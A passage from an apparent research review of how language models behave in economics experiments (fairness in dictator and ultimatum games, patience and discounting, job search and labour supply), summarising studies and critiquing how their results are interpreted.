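Only the adviser prompt adds that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, so the first column doesn't measure a default preference or prove that a small change of viewpoint removes a model's sense of fairness. Scout may simply have followed the instruction. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 are more surprising, because they advised a client who wanted as many points as possible to give away half the pot.

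*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) avoids this problem. It had six models play the ultimatum game for themselves or advise a user who was playing it. The user asked how much to propose and why, without stating a goal. Four of the six models still recommended offering less than they offered for themselves. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B. With $10 to divide with another AI, it offered roughly 92% when playing for itself and recommended roughly 7% when advising a person.

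Some models do show the adviser effect, but it needn't mean that their preferences are incoherent. An assistant has no use for $10, while the person asking for advice does. A lawyer who gives generously to charity still doesn't give away her client's settlement. On this reading, a model that is generous with its own imaginary money and careful with a user's is behaving consistently, as an assistant trained to be helpful. Researchers who want to know how a model will negotiate for someone should test it in that role.

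### Changes that leave the even split alone

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models in the ordinary dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse the split. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all now old. Each model answered each of ten neutral versions of the question ten times. The researchers then varied the amount, the unit (dollars, bitcoin, litres of water, kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, the standing instruction a company places before the user's message.

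Most models centred on an even split throughout. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from it, whatever the unit or amount. Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" mostly had little effect, but the long prompts that DeepSeek and xAI use for their own chatbots made models from several other companies more generous. Gemini was erratic, giving away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amounts grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

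Describing the dictator as a particular person also had little effect on most models' offers. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, with details such as age, job, education and city, and told the models to answer as each of them. The persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any other model. It mostly changed how the models explained their offers. For example, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% when playing Kathleen, an accountant, and justified the offer in terms of professional balance.

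A role prompt has a much larger effect when it names the value itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model gave 46.4% of the money with no assigned role, only slightly more (49.1%) when the prompt called it a generous decision maker, and 22.1% when the prompt called it a selfish one. An experimenter who changes only a character's job or home town may see little effect, but that doesn't show that the model's giving is fixed.

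### Hiding the game

Cook and colleagues also rewrote the dictator game so that models would be less likely to recognise it, a method they call masking. In one version, the user can sell yen to an exchange service at full price or offer them to a friend at a discount. In another, a landlord can cut a tenant's rent. In a third, a currency trader can sell a position to an institution at a discount or close it at the market price. In each version, the discount corresponds to the gift in the original game, and the giver keeps the most money by giving no discount.

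Offers usually fell, and they fell most in the more technical and anonymous versions. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the two currency versions. OLMo 2, which had given slightly over half in the plain game, gave between 6% and 22% in the landlord versions. There were exceptions. Phi 4 recommended a 53% discount on the yen, and Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the plain game, cut the rent by about 12%.

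The researchers suggest that masking works partly because it leads models away from what they have read about dictator games, and the models' written reasoning gives this some support. But masking changes the moral question as well as the wording. The plain game begins with a pot that two people must divide, which suggests that both have a claim to it. In the masked game with yen, the money belongs to the user, and traders aren't normally expected to give money to banks. Someone could split a windfall with a stranger but refuse the bank a discount, while disliking inequality just as much in both cases. Most of the masked prompts also ask for advice, so they combine masking with the adviser effect. One of the landlord prompts asks for a forecast of what the landlord will do instead of a choice.

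In the yen version, the buyer was sometimes the user's best friend and sometimes an acquaintance. People generally share more with those they feel close to, but in the five models with published figures, the two buyers' discounts differed by no more than about two percentage points, and Gemma 3 offered no discount to either. This similarity is harder to reconcile with concern for the other person.

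### Changing generosity from inside

Two groups looked for a general setting for generosity inside the model. No such setting should exist if an even split is only a reaction to certain phrases.

Cook and colleagues used much the same method that Leng and Nguyen used for risk to find a direction for fairness, which they call a control vector. Their paired prompts differed only in whether they described a "rationally optimizing" agent or a "fair and equitable" one. They built the vector from the currency-trading version of the dictator game, but it also worked well on the plain version. Pushing models towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing them towards fairness moved offers towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share when pushed strongly enough towards fairness.

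Zhang and colleagues studied their small Llama model in more detail with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the features under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts and selected the 2,048 that differed most reliably, out of more than eight million. Then they kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt.

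The features that had the largest effect on giving were also more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. Replacing them lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for features associated with quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that fairness in this model may have more to do with deliberation than with an automatic response. This is at most a hint, because the crude split between the two groups rests on 90 sample questions of each type.

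More importantly, the same adjustment carried over to other games without any role prompt. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money hoping the other player will return some, the model normally invested 16.4% of what it had. Adjusting it toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and adjusting it the other way lowered it to 2.8%. The adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing, so it wasn't just making the model write bigger numbers.

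In the ultimatum game, pushing the model toward generosity raised both its offers and the lowest offer it would accept. This looks like a standard of fairness applied to both proposer and responder, because someone who simply wanted others to have more would accept lower offers.

These experiments are good evidence that at least some models represent fair and selfish behaviour in a general way. They don't show that this representation explains the models' default behaviour, because both groups, like Leng and Nguyen, found it by explicitly asking for fair or selfish behaviour. The masking results are another reason for caution, because a model can represent fairness in general and still not apply it to a currency trade.

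### Proposers and responders

Araujo and Uhlig asked their six models what they would offer in the ultimatum game and, separately, the smallest share they would accept. The pots ranged from $10 to $10,000, and the opponents were human or AI. The table averages over pot sizes and opponent types.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | 12% |
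| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral v0.2 (7B) | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to the selfish solution in both roles. In one explanation, it said that a rational responder accepts anything above zero, so offering 1% maximises the return. This is the textbook answer, but it is bad advice when the responder is human. When GPT-5 mini advised a person playing against another person, it recommended offering only about 3%, which most people would probably refuse. A proposer who wanted the most money would offer enough for the responder to accept.

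The responders' answers also provide a separate measure of envy. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder offered a share s of less than half gets s − e(1 − 2s) by accepting and nothing by refusing, so they accept when

s > e / (1 + 2e)

With the human average of 0.426 for envy, this threshold is 23%, which is close to what people do. The two equally good sets of weights given earlier for Phi 4 predict very different behaviour. With an envy of 1.82, it would refuse any offer below 39%, but with an envy of 0.21 it would refuse only offers below 15%. Asking Phi 4 to play the responder would show which set is more accurate, but Araujo and Uhlig did not test that model.

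The small Llama and Mistral models offered well over half, which no inequality-averse player should do. Their explanations mostly concerned the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give the other player $9, to make acceptance as likely as possible. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that such offers reflect this risk and not altruism. Fear of refusal seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since nearly anyone would accept $5, which would leave the user five times as much. The models are also very small, and some of their explanations wrongly called an overgenerous split a Nash equilibrium. The researchers warn that a stated reason doesn't establish how a model arrived at its offer.

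A more direct way to test for fear of refusal is to compare offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, with those in the dictator game, where they can't. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten larger models on both games with nearly identical instructions. A proposer who worries about refusal should offer more in the ultimatum game. Only five models did so fairly consistently: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, which fear of refusal can't explain.

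DeepSeek-R1 was the most strategic. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, although it often offered more after working out the smallest amount the other player would accept. The instructions came from an experiment in India that had worded them to encourage low offers, so the models would probably give more by default. The two games can still be compared because both used the same wording.

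The same study tested whether larger stakes make models less generous. The Indian proposers offered a smaller share as the pot rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, which makes strategic sense because responders lose more money by refusing 10% of a larger pot. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered its offers. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, a pot ten times larger lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 percentage points for four models, made no difference for GPT-5 mini and raised Gemma 3's offer. The stability that Cook and colleagues found across pot sizes in dictator games therefore doesn't extend to ultimatum games, although players have different reasons to respond to the stakes in the two games.

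### Equality, appearances or memory

A model that cares about equality should also favour it when dividing things between other people. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide a few indivisible goods among people who valued them differently. In the paper's introductory example, one division gives two people goods worth 35 to each of them, while another gives them goods worth 45 and 65. The second division is better for both people but unequal.

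People in an earlier experiment often chose the most equal division in problems like this. The models rarely did, even when the prompt asked for the fairest one. They more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, and when the prompt didn't mention fairness, they tended to maximise the total value. When the researchers listed the possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the equal one as the fairest. These two models often failed to construct an equal division themselves, perhaps because that takes more working out than dividing $100 by two.

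So models may choose 50/50 just because it is an obvious number. A good way to check is to change what a gift is worth. Suppose the dictator has $100 and the experimenter multiplies every gift by four. Someone who wants equality gives $20, which leaves both players with $80. Someone who just splits the starting amount in half gives $50. An altruist gives more than they would without the multiplier, because the recipient now gets four dollars for each dollar given. In a test of this kind, GPT-3.5 split the starting amount in half, while GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. Neither result supports the view that these models split money evenly because they dislike inequality.

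Cook and colleagues put more weight on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters presumably like answers that sound fair. They cite a 2024 study by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4 described its own personality more favourably when the questions suggested that somebody was assessing it. Social desirability explains the masking results well, since a model has no obvious way to look kind in a currency trade.

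This explanation fits the table of viewpoints less well. If the models' generosity mainly came from flattering the user, they should give most when the user receives the money. Llama 4 Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models gave the user far less than they gave an anonymous Player B. Even without flattery, a general habit of sounding fair could still explain the even splits. None of these studies compared a base model with the assistant made from it, which would be the most direct test of whether alignment training produces the even split.

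The Mistral results fit better with memorization, since the larger offers came with textbook-like wording, "Player A and Player B are playing a bargaining game". Phi 4's remark about commonly accepted offers also suggests memorization. But if models are reproducing experimental results, they are reproducing those of the wrong game, because human dictators give far less than half, while ultimatum proposers offer 40–50%. Araujo and Uhlig looked for copied experimental results in their models' explanations and found little sign of them. GPT-5 mini's explanation suggests that a model can just as well reproduce the theory, in which the selfish choice is best.

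Models may also have learned inaccurate information about how people behave. When Polachek and colleagues added a sentence to the ultimatum game telling the models to respond as a human would, seven of the ten models offered more, although most of those seven were already offering more than the Indian participants.

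## Patience: how models trade money now against money later

Tests of patience offer one person a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. Waiting seems the better choice for anyone who doesn't need the cash this week. On a standard questionnaire of such choices, language models wait so often that they appear several times more patient than people. In other tasks they appear extremely impatient, and one small model showed both patterns in a single study.

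### Discount rates and the Kirby questionnaire

Psychologists often describe how a payment loses value with delay using the hyperbolic formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, k is the discount rate and V is what the payment is worth today. The value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so choices can reverse as the dates move. Someone with a k of 0.013 values $100 in 60 days at $56, so they would rather have $70 today. If both payments are a year further off, they prefer the $100. A person who discounted by the same percentage every day would never switch like this.

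The Kirby questionnaire estimates k from 27 choices. Each choice has a k at which the two payments are equally good. For $31 today or $85 in 7 days, it is

k = (85/31 − 1) / 7 ≈ 0.25

so anyone with a lower k should wait. The scorer tries a series of candidate values and keeps the one that agrees with the most answers.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with the questionnaire. Its human figures come from a 1999 study by Kris Kirby and colleagues, which compared heroin users in treatment with people who did not use drugs. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for $100 in 30 days.

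| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B, as an adult with a stable job | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B, as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, as an adult with a stable job | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

The heroin role multiplied k by about 1.6 in both Qwen models, fairly close to the ratio of 1.9 between the two groups of people. But it lowered the value of the delayed $100 by only $2 or $4, whereas the two human groups differ by $15. The scoring is also coarse, since it can only return values that fall between two neighbouring questions, so a few changed answers could account for the whole shift.

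The models' low k is not clearly a default preference either. The comparison prompt for the Qwen models was itself a role prompt. It described a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, who has little reason to take money early. The results table lists Claude and Gemini without version numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the hyperbolic curve fits language models.

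### Searching for the switch point

The same researchers then tried a more demanding method on the two Qwen models. They kept today's payment and the delay fixed, and varied the later payment, up to 20 times today's, until the model changed its answer.

When Qwen3-4B answered with a single word, the search found a switch point for 26 of the 27 questions. The median k at those points was 0.018, compared with 0.0025 from the questionnaire. The model was therefore five times as patient as the human controls by the questionnaire estimate, but slightly less patient than them by the search estimate.

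When the model reasoned briefly before answering, the search found a switch point for fewer questions, only 10. Offered $31 today or $85 in a week, the model took the $31 and mentioned possible inflation. It still took the $31 over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7. In the heroin role, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, although it argued for taking the money now both times.

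By contrast, Qwen3-8B in the heroin role, with reasoning, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, on the grounds that delaying gratification might help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. The model apparently drew on a story about recovering addicts rather than the impulsiveness that Kirby measured, and a role prompt about poverty could just as easily lead a model to draw on a story about thrift.

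Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switch point as a sign of extreme impatience, but it could also mean that the model chose to wait at every amount. That seems likelier for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which had a switch point on only 8 questions but a low k on the questionnaire. The method also assumes that each question has only one switch point. Still, the one-dollar reversals and the gap between the two estimates are strong evidence that these two small models have no stable discount rate. Claude and Gemini did not go through the search, so their estimate of 0.0016 remains untested.

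### What patience looks like inside a model

To study how the choice is made internally, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Adding one sentence with an eight-month deadline made the model switch from the later payment to the earlier one. The researchers copied activations from a run with one time horizon into a run with a different one or none, and checked which copies changed the choice.

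The parts that mattered were in the upper half of the model's 36 layers, and the most important attention component (a part that moves information between words) was in layer 24. While reading the prompt, the model represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this ordering became a binary signal for sooner or later. Adding a "long-term" direction to layer 22 made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, by the study's measure.

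This shows that the choice depends on an internal representation of time, which a memorised phrase would not need. It doesn't show a discount rate, because a question with two possible answers has to end in a two-way signal, whatever computation came before it. The same layers could also be used to detect, with about 95% accuracy, whether an earlier reasoning step had gone wrong, so they are not specific to patience.

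### Looking for a job

Cook and colleagues, whose dictator games featured in the previous section, measured patience without asking about it. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. Accepting an offer means earning that wage every day from then on. Refusing it means collecting the benefit and seeing another offer tomorrow. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the reservation wage reveals a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow. If w is the reservation wage and b the benefit, then

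w − b = G × δ / (1 − δ)

where G is the average amount by which tomorrow's offer beats w, counting worse offers as zero. The left side is what the worker loses today by refusing an offer of w, and the right side is what the chance of something better is worth. Suppose the benefit is $100 and tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. A worker whose reservation wage is $150 has a G of $25 and a δ of 0.67. One who holds out for $190 has a G of $5 and a δ of 0.95.

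Many answers fit no value of the discount factor δ. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit, which leaves the worker permanently worse off than staying unemployed. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any wage. Other models had no clear reservation wage, or had one below the benefit.

The table shows how often each model had a clear reservation wage, and how often some value of δ could explain that wage. Cook and colleagues also presented the same problem as the sale of a financial asset, because many models had recognised the job version as a textbook exercise. The last two columns give the δ that their regressions predict for each version, at average settings and with a benefit below the average wage.

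| Model | Experiments with a clear reservation wage | Share that some δ explains | δ, selling an asset | δ, looking for a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 81% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 71% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 68% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 43% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 44% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
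| OLMo 2 | 226 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | 0% | – | – |

Taken literally, these levels of impatience are absurd, since a daily δ of 0.8 makes $100 in 30 days worth about 12 cents today. Cook and colleagues had expected models to be impatient, because alignment training rewards answers that satisfy the user immediately.

Error is a better explanation. The job prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income and gave a daily chance of dying. A worker with that goal should prefer money sooner only because they might not live to collect it, so δ should equal the daily chance of survival. A much lower δ means that the model accepted an offer too early. Raising the chance of death should also have lowered the reservation wage, but it had no detectable effect in seven of the eight models and raised the wage in the eighth, OLMo 2. The reservation wage did rise with the average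 wage on offer, as if the models were following a rule of thumb about what counts as a decent offer.

Role prompts describing different people barely changed the answers. A control vector for risk moved Phi 4's δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but left Gemma 3's unchanged.

### Answers that match an interest rate

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked models how much money they would need in one year, or in ten years, to make it as attractive as $100 now, instead of offering them a choice. They put these and twelve other questions, mostly about lotteries, to seven models 100 times each, and compared the median answers with surveys from 53 countries. The models appear to have been GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

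In the typical model's answers, $100 now was equivalent to $105 in one year or $259 in ten. Across the countries and models together, the medians were $200 and $1,000. Although the prompt included a statement that no calculation was needed, $259 is the value of $100 after ten years at 10% compound interest, and the highest ten-year answer, $310, is its value at 12%. The lowest, $150, is $100 plus ten years of simple interest at 5%.

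Erdem and Ashok fitted a model with two parameters, one for a special attachment to money now and one for the yearly discount factor. They report a yearly factor above 1 for four of the models, which would mean valuing money more the longer it takes to arrive. This looks like a mistake, because a factor above 1 would require a larger payment for waiting one year than for waiting ten, yet no model's median was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten. Their result for Gemini, an attachment to the present of 1.13 where 1 is neutral, is more believable. The formula gives that value for answers of $100 for one year and $310 for ten, which imply no interest for one year and 12% a year for ten. A model could easily produce that pair by looking up a plausible interest rate separately for each question.

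They also found that the models' answers overall were most similar to Tanzania's, and suggest this may be because East African workers rated models' outputs. But some country had to be the closest match, and eight of the fourteen questions were about attitudes to risk, so the similarity is weak evidence about the models' patience.

### Older models and the language of the prompt

Two years earlier, models had looked much less patient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, with implied interest of 5% to 200% a year. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about 22% of the time, however large it was. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but even when it was asked in English about dollars, its choices implied an annual discount rate of 119%, so $100 in a year was worth $46 now. The human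 studies used for comparison found rates of 4% to 30%.

The researchers asked GPT-4 in 22 languages to test a theory about grammar. English generally marks the future ("I will go to the cinema tomorrow"), while German speakers can use the present tense ("I go to the cinema tomorrow"). The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that speakers of languages like German save more, perhaps because the future feels less separate from the present. GPT-4 was slightly more patient in such languages, with an estimated annual rate of 172% to 195%, against 195% to 221% in the others. When it was asked to reason first, the rates fell to 121% to 137% and 130% to 147% respectively, and the two ranges overlapped.

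Differences between individual languages were far larger. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian, and the ranking of languages changed considerably when it reasoned before answering. Grammar is also hard to separate from wealth. Most of the ten languages in the patient group, including Swedish, Danish, Finnish, German and Japanese, are spoken in rich countries, where people may write more about saving. The experiment shows that the language of a prompt can greatly change a model's apparent patience, but it is weak evidence that tense is the reason.

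### Preference or interest calculation

Experiments on people have a similar problem. Anyone who can save and borrow at 5% should take every later payment that returns more than 5%, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against it and spend the money today. Their choices then reflect the interest rate they face, and their impatience shows in how much they borrow. Many people can't borrow cheaply, which is one reason a shortage of cash before payday can look like impatience. When a model gives $105 in a year as the equivalent of $100 today, that is a reasonable answer to a finance question and need not reflect the model's preferences.

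Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the models' choices. Discounting at 5% a year would give a k of about 0.00014, less than a tenth of Claude's and Gemini's, so those models must have turned down some later payments that paid more than a savings account would. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models the choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with no deadline. GPT-5.4 took the later payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000, a return of about 18% a year, and every time when it was $300,000. For the same amounts, Claude Opus 4.7 took it 81% and 100% of the time. Both models seem to want a return well above normal interest for a ten-year wait, perhaps because a ten-year promise might be broken. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly followed the order of the options, choosing the later payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first.

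The strongest models at least handle the dates correctly. When the prompt asked for the greatest benefit within one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always chose it. Opus switched to the larger sum once the deadline reached ten years, which is the right point to switch with these options, although the researchers dismiss it as a crude cutoff. Smaller models often failed the test, and reasoning may not fully solve the problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent in general, but it still lists a poor grasp of how money loses value over time among the remaining differences from people.

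A researcher could separate preference from calculation by stating the interest rate. If the prompt says that savings pay 20%, a model that only calculates should treat $120 in a year as equal to $100 now. Answers above the calculated amount at several different rates would be better evidence of impatience than a single estimate of the discount parameter k.

### What delay means to a system that does not wait

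People discount the future because they get hungry, might die or might never receive the money. When Goli and Singh had GPT-4 explain its choices, it cited similar reasons, such as urgent needs, better uses for the money and the risk that something would go wrong. It mentioned risk more often as the delay grew. These reasons don't apply to a model that will never receive the money and whose conversation ends after the answer.

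*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model that was asked how it knew where it would switch from the early payment to the later one. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and had simulated a typical human pattern. This is weak evidence, since alignment training teaches assistants to talk about themselves this way, but the reply describes the task accurately.

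Delay does affect the person an assistant works for. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five current models whether a user should accept between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, and changed only the user's country. GLM-5.2 accepted an average of $1.10 for users in Africa and $6.30 for users in Europe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted $13.10 and $20.70. The wording of the question changed some models' answers a lot. With one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3 accepted only the full $25 in all 193 countries.

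A country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation in the answers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while a survey measure of how patient its people are explained less than 30% for every model. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seem to value an hour's delay by the earnings lost, which is different from applying a discount rate. Naming a poor country can therefore make a model accept less money for its user's time, even if the prompt never mentions money troubles.

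## Work and leisure: what models ask to be paid and how they respond to hard work

An hour of waiting has a price because the person could have spent it earning money or enjoying themselves. Economists explain working hours in the same way. Suppose a worker has 80 hours a week to divide between a job and leisure. She earns $20 an hour, has no other income, and values her week according to

U = ln(c) + ln(L)

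where c is her weekly spending in dollars and L is her hours of leisure. Under this formula, another hour of leisure is worth c/L dollars to her. If that is more than her wage, she should work less, and if it is less, she should work more.

At 40 hours of work she spends $800 and has 40 hours of leisure, so an hour of leisure is worth $20. That equals her wage, so she has no reason to change her hours. If she inherited an income of $400 a week and still worked 40 hours, she would spend $1,200 and value an hour of leisure at $30. That is more than her wage, so she would cut back. At 30 hours she would spend $1,000, have 50 hours of leisure and value an hour at $20 again. The ten-hour reduction is a pure income effect. If she inherited $2,000 a week instead, even her first hour of work would take away leisure worth $25. Her reservation wage would then be above her pay, and she would quit.

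Unlike the inheritance, a raise doesn't change how many hours she works. At $40 an hour and without the inheritance, 40 hours of work bring in $1,600, and an hour of leisure is worth $40 to her, which again equals her wage. With this formula, the effects of the extra income and the higher cost of time off cancel exactly, though among real workers either can be stronger.

Language models don't earn wages or have leisure time, so researchers have measured several different things under the heading of work. A model can solve the worker's problem as a textbook exercise, predict what human job applicants would choose, or set hours or pay while playing the role of a worker or someone's assistant. It can also choose between tasks that it then has to carry out, or stop working altogether. Only these last choices bear directly on a model's default preferences.

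### Textbook problems and human applicants

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on multiple-choice microeconomics questions, including a module on labour supply. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did relatively well on labour-supply functions, but much worse when they had to plan spending over several years. They often solved an easier problem than the one set. For example, in 36% of its wrong answers about spending plans, Claude treated two years of income as if it all arrived at once. The early reasoning model o1-preview did best on all 13 topics it was tested on, and current models would presumably do better still. But a perfect score would show only that a model can work out how much someone with given preferences should work.

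The best available comparison for predictions about people is an experiment that Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais published in 2017. Applicants for an American call-centre job chose between a standard 40-hour week in the office and the same job with another arrangement, such as working from home. The two options paid different wages, so applicants' choices showed how much pay they would give up for each arrangement.

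Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, gave the same choices to eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. They also tested ten decision models, a new type of model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. As the wage gap grew, applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly. The average distance from the applicants' curve was $1.14 an hour for the best decision model and $1.55 an hour for the best language model.

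The models may switch abruptly because a model that answers the same questions hundreds of times is more like one applicant with a clear reservation wage, not because it misunderstands jobs. The human applicants had different tastes, and each might also have switched sharply, but at a different wage. Saxena and colleagues gave the models 1,000 personas for a separate survey about spending, but they describe none for the job choices. The abrupt switch is still a serious flaw for anyone simulating a labour market, since a small pay rise would attract either nobody or everybody.

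The 2017 results may also have been in the models' training data. The human curve excludes the 25–30% of applicants who, by Mas and Pallais's estimate, were choosing at random, while almost none of the models chose at random.

### Choosing hours for a worker

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to make a model decide whether to work, used GPT-3.5 to run a simulated economy with 100 workers. One of them, Adam Mills, was a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York who expected to earn $84,144.58 that month and had $12,456.42 in savings. The prompt listed his taxes, the price of goods and the interest rate, and GPT-3.5 had to give his willingness to work as a number from 0 to 1.

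Over 240 simulated months, the expected wage had a statistically significant effect on willingness to work for 60 of the 100 workers, and savings had a significant effect for 56. Chance alone would produce about five in each case. Li and colleagues say this agrees with common sense about how people decide. However, the published counts don't include the direction of the effects, and savings would show an income effect only if they made people work less. The prompts also told anyone who had skipped a month that they had become unemployed and had no income, which the researchers expected to make that worker keener to take a job.

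Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, ran a much more controlled test with versions of Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-mini and Qwen. The model chose a worker's weekly hours from 27 options between 5 and 70. For each option the prompt showed the worker's income, fatigue and unmet need, along with a total score:

score = c − F(h) − 0.5 × max(0, 400 − c)

Here c is weekly income after tax and transfers, and F(h) is fatigue, which rises with roughly the fourth power of hours. The last term is a penalty for having less than $400 a week.

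The prompt therefore gives the models the whole utility function, with the score already calculated for every option. When told simply to pick the highest score, the models did so in 899 of 900 runs, which shows that they can identify it. The researchers also built in the income effect. Above $400, each extra dollar adds one point, so a windfall doesn't change the highest-scoring number of hours. Below $400, each extra dollar adds 1.5 points, which makes the highest-scoring working week for a poor worker about 14% longer than it would be at one point per dollar.

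In a follow-up, the researchers removed parts of this help. With scores on display, the models' top choice was correct in all 89 valid answers. With only the formula, it was correct in 26 of 90, and with only the income, fatigue and need figures, in 3 of 89. Without the formula, a point of fatigue has no stated dollar value, so other weightings are just as defensible and the low score doesn't necessarily mean the models chose badly. The answers given without the formula or scores are the most likely to reveal a default preference between money and rest, but the researchers used them only to measure agreement with their own weights.

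In most of the 4,500 runs, the prompt also described a platform that wanted more work completed. Claude still chose the highest-scoring hours in 711 of 720 such runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours in 196 and shorter hours in 11, Qwen chose longer hours in some runs and shorter hours in others, and GLM mostly chose shorter hours. GPT-mini and Qwen increased hours mainly for the two lowest-paid of the five workers, who worked on average 4.4 and 3.1 hours a week more than was best for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models gave extra weight to basic needs when their instructions conflicted, but this is only one possible reading because the workers also differed in wages and fatigue.

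### What models charge for a user's time

An assistant may also have to decide what its user's comfort is worth. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to accept or refuse offers on behalf of a user, such as a partial refund for waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined a model's price as the refund at which it would accept the offer half the time. The table gives prices for a 60-minute wait, for prompts in four languages.

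| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

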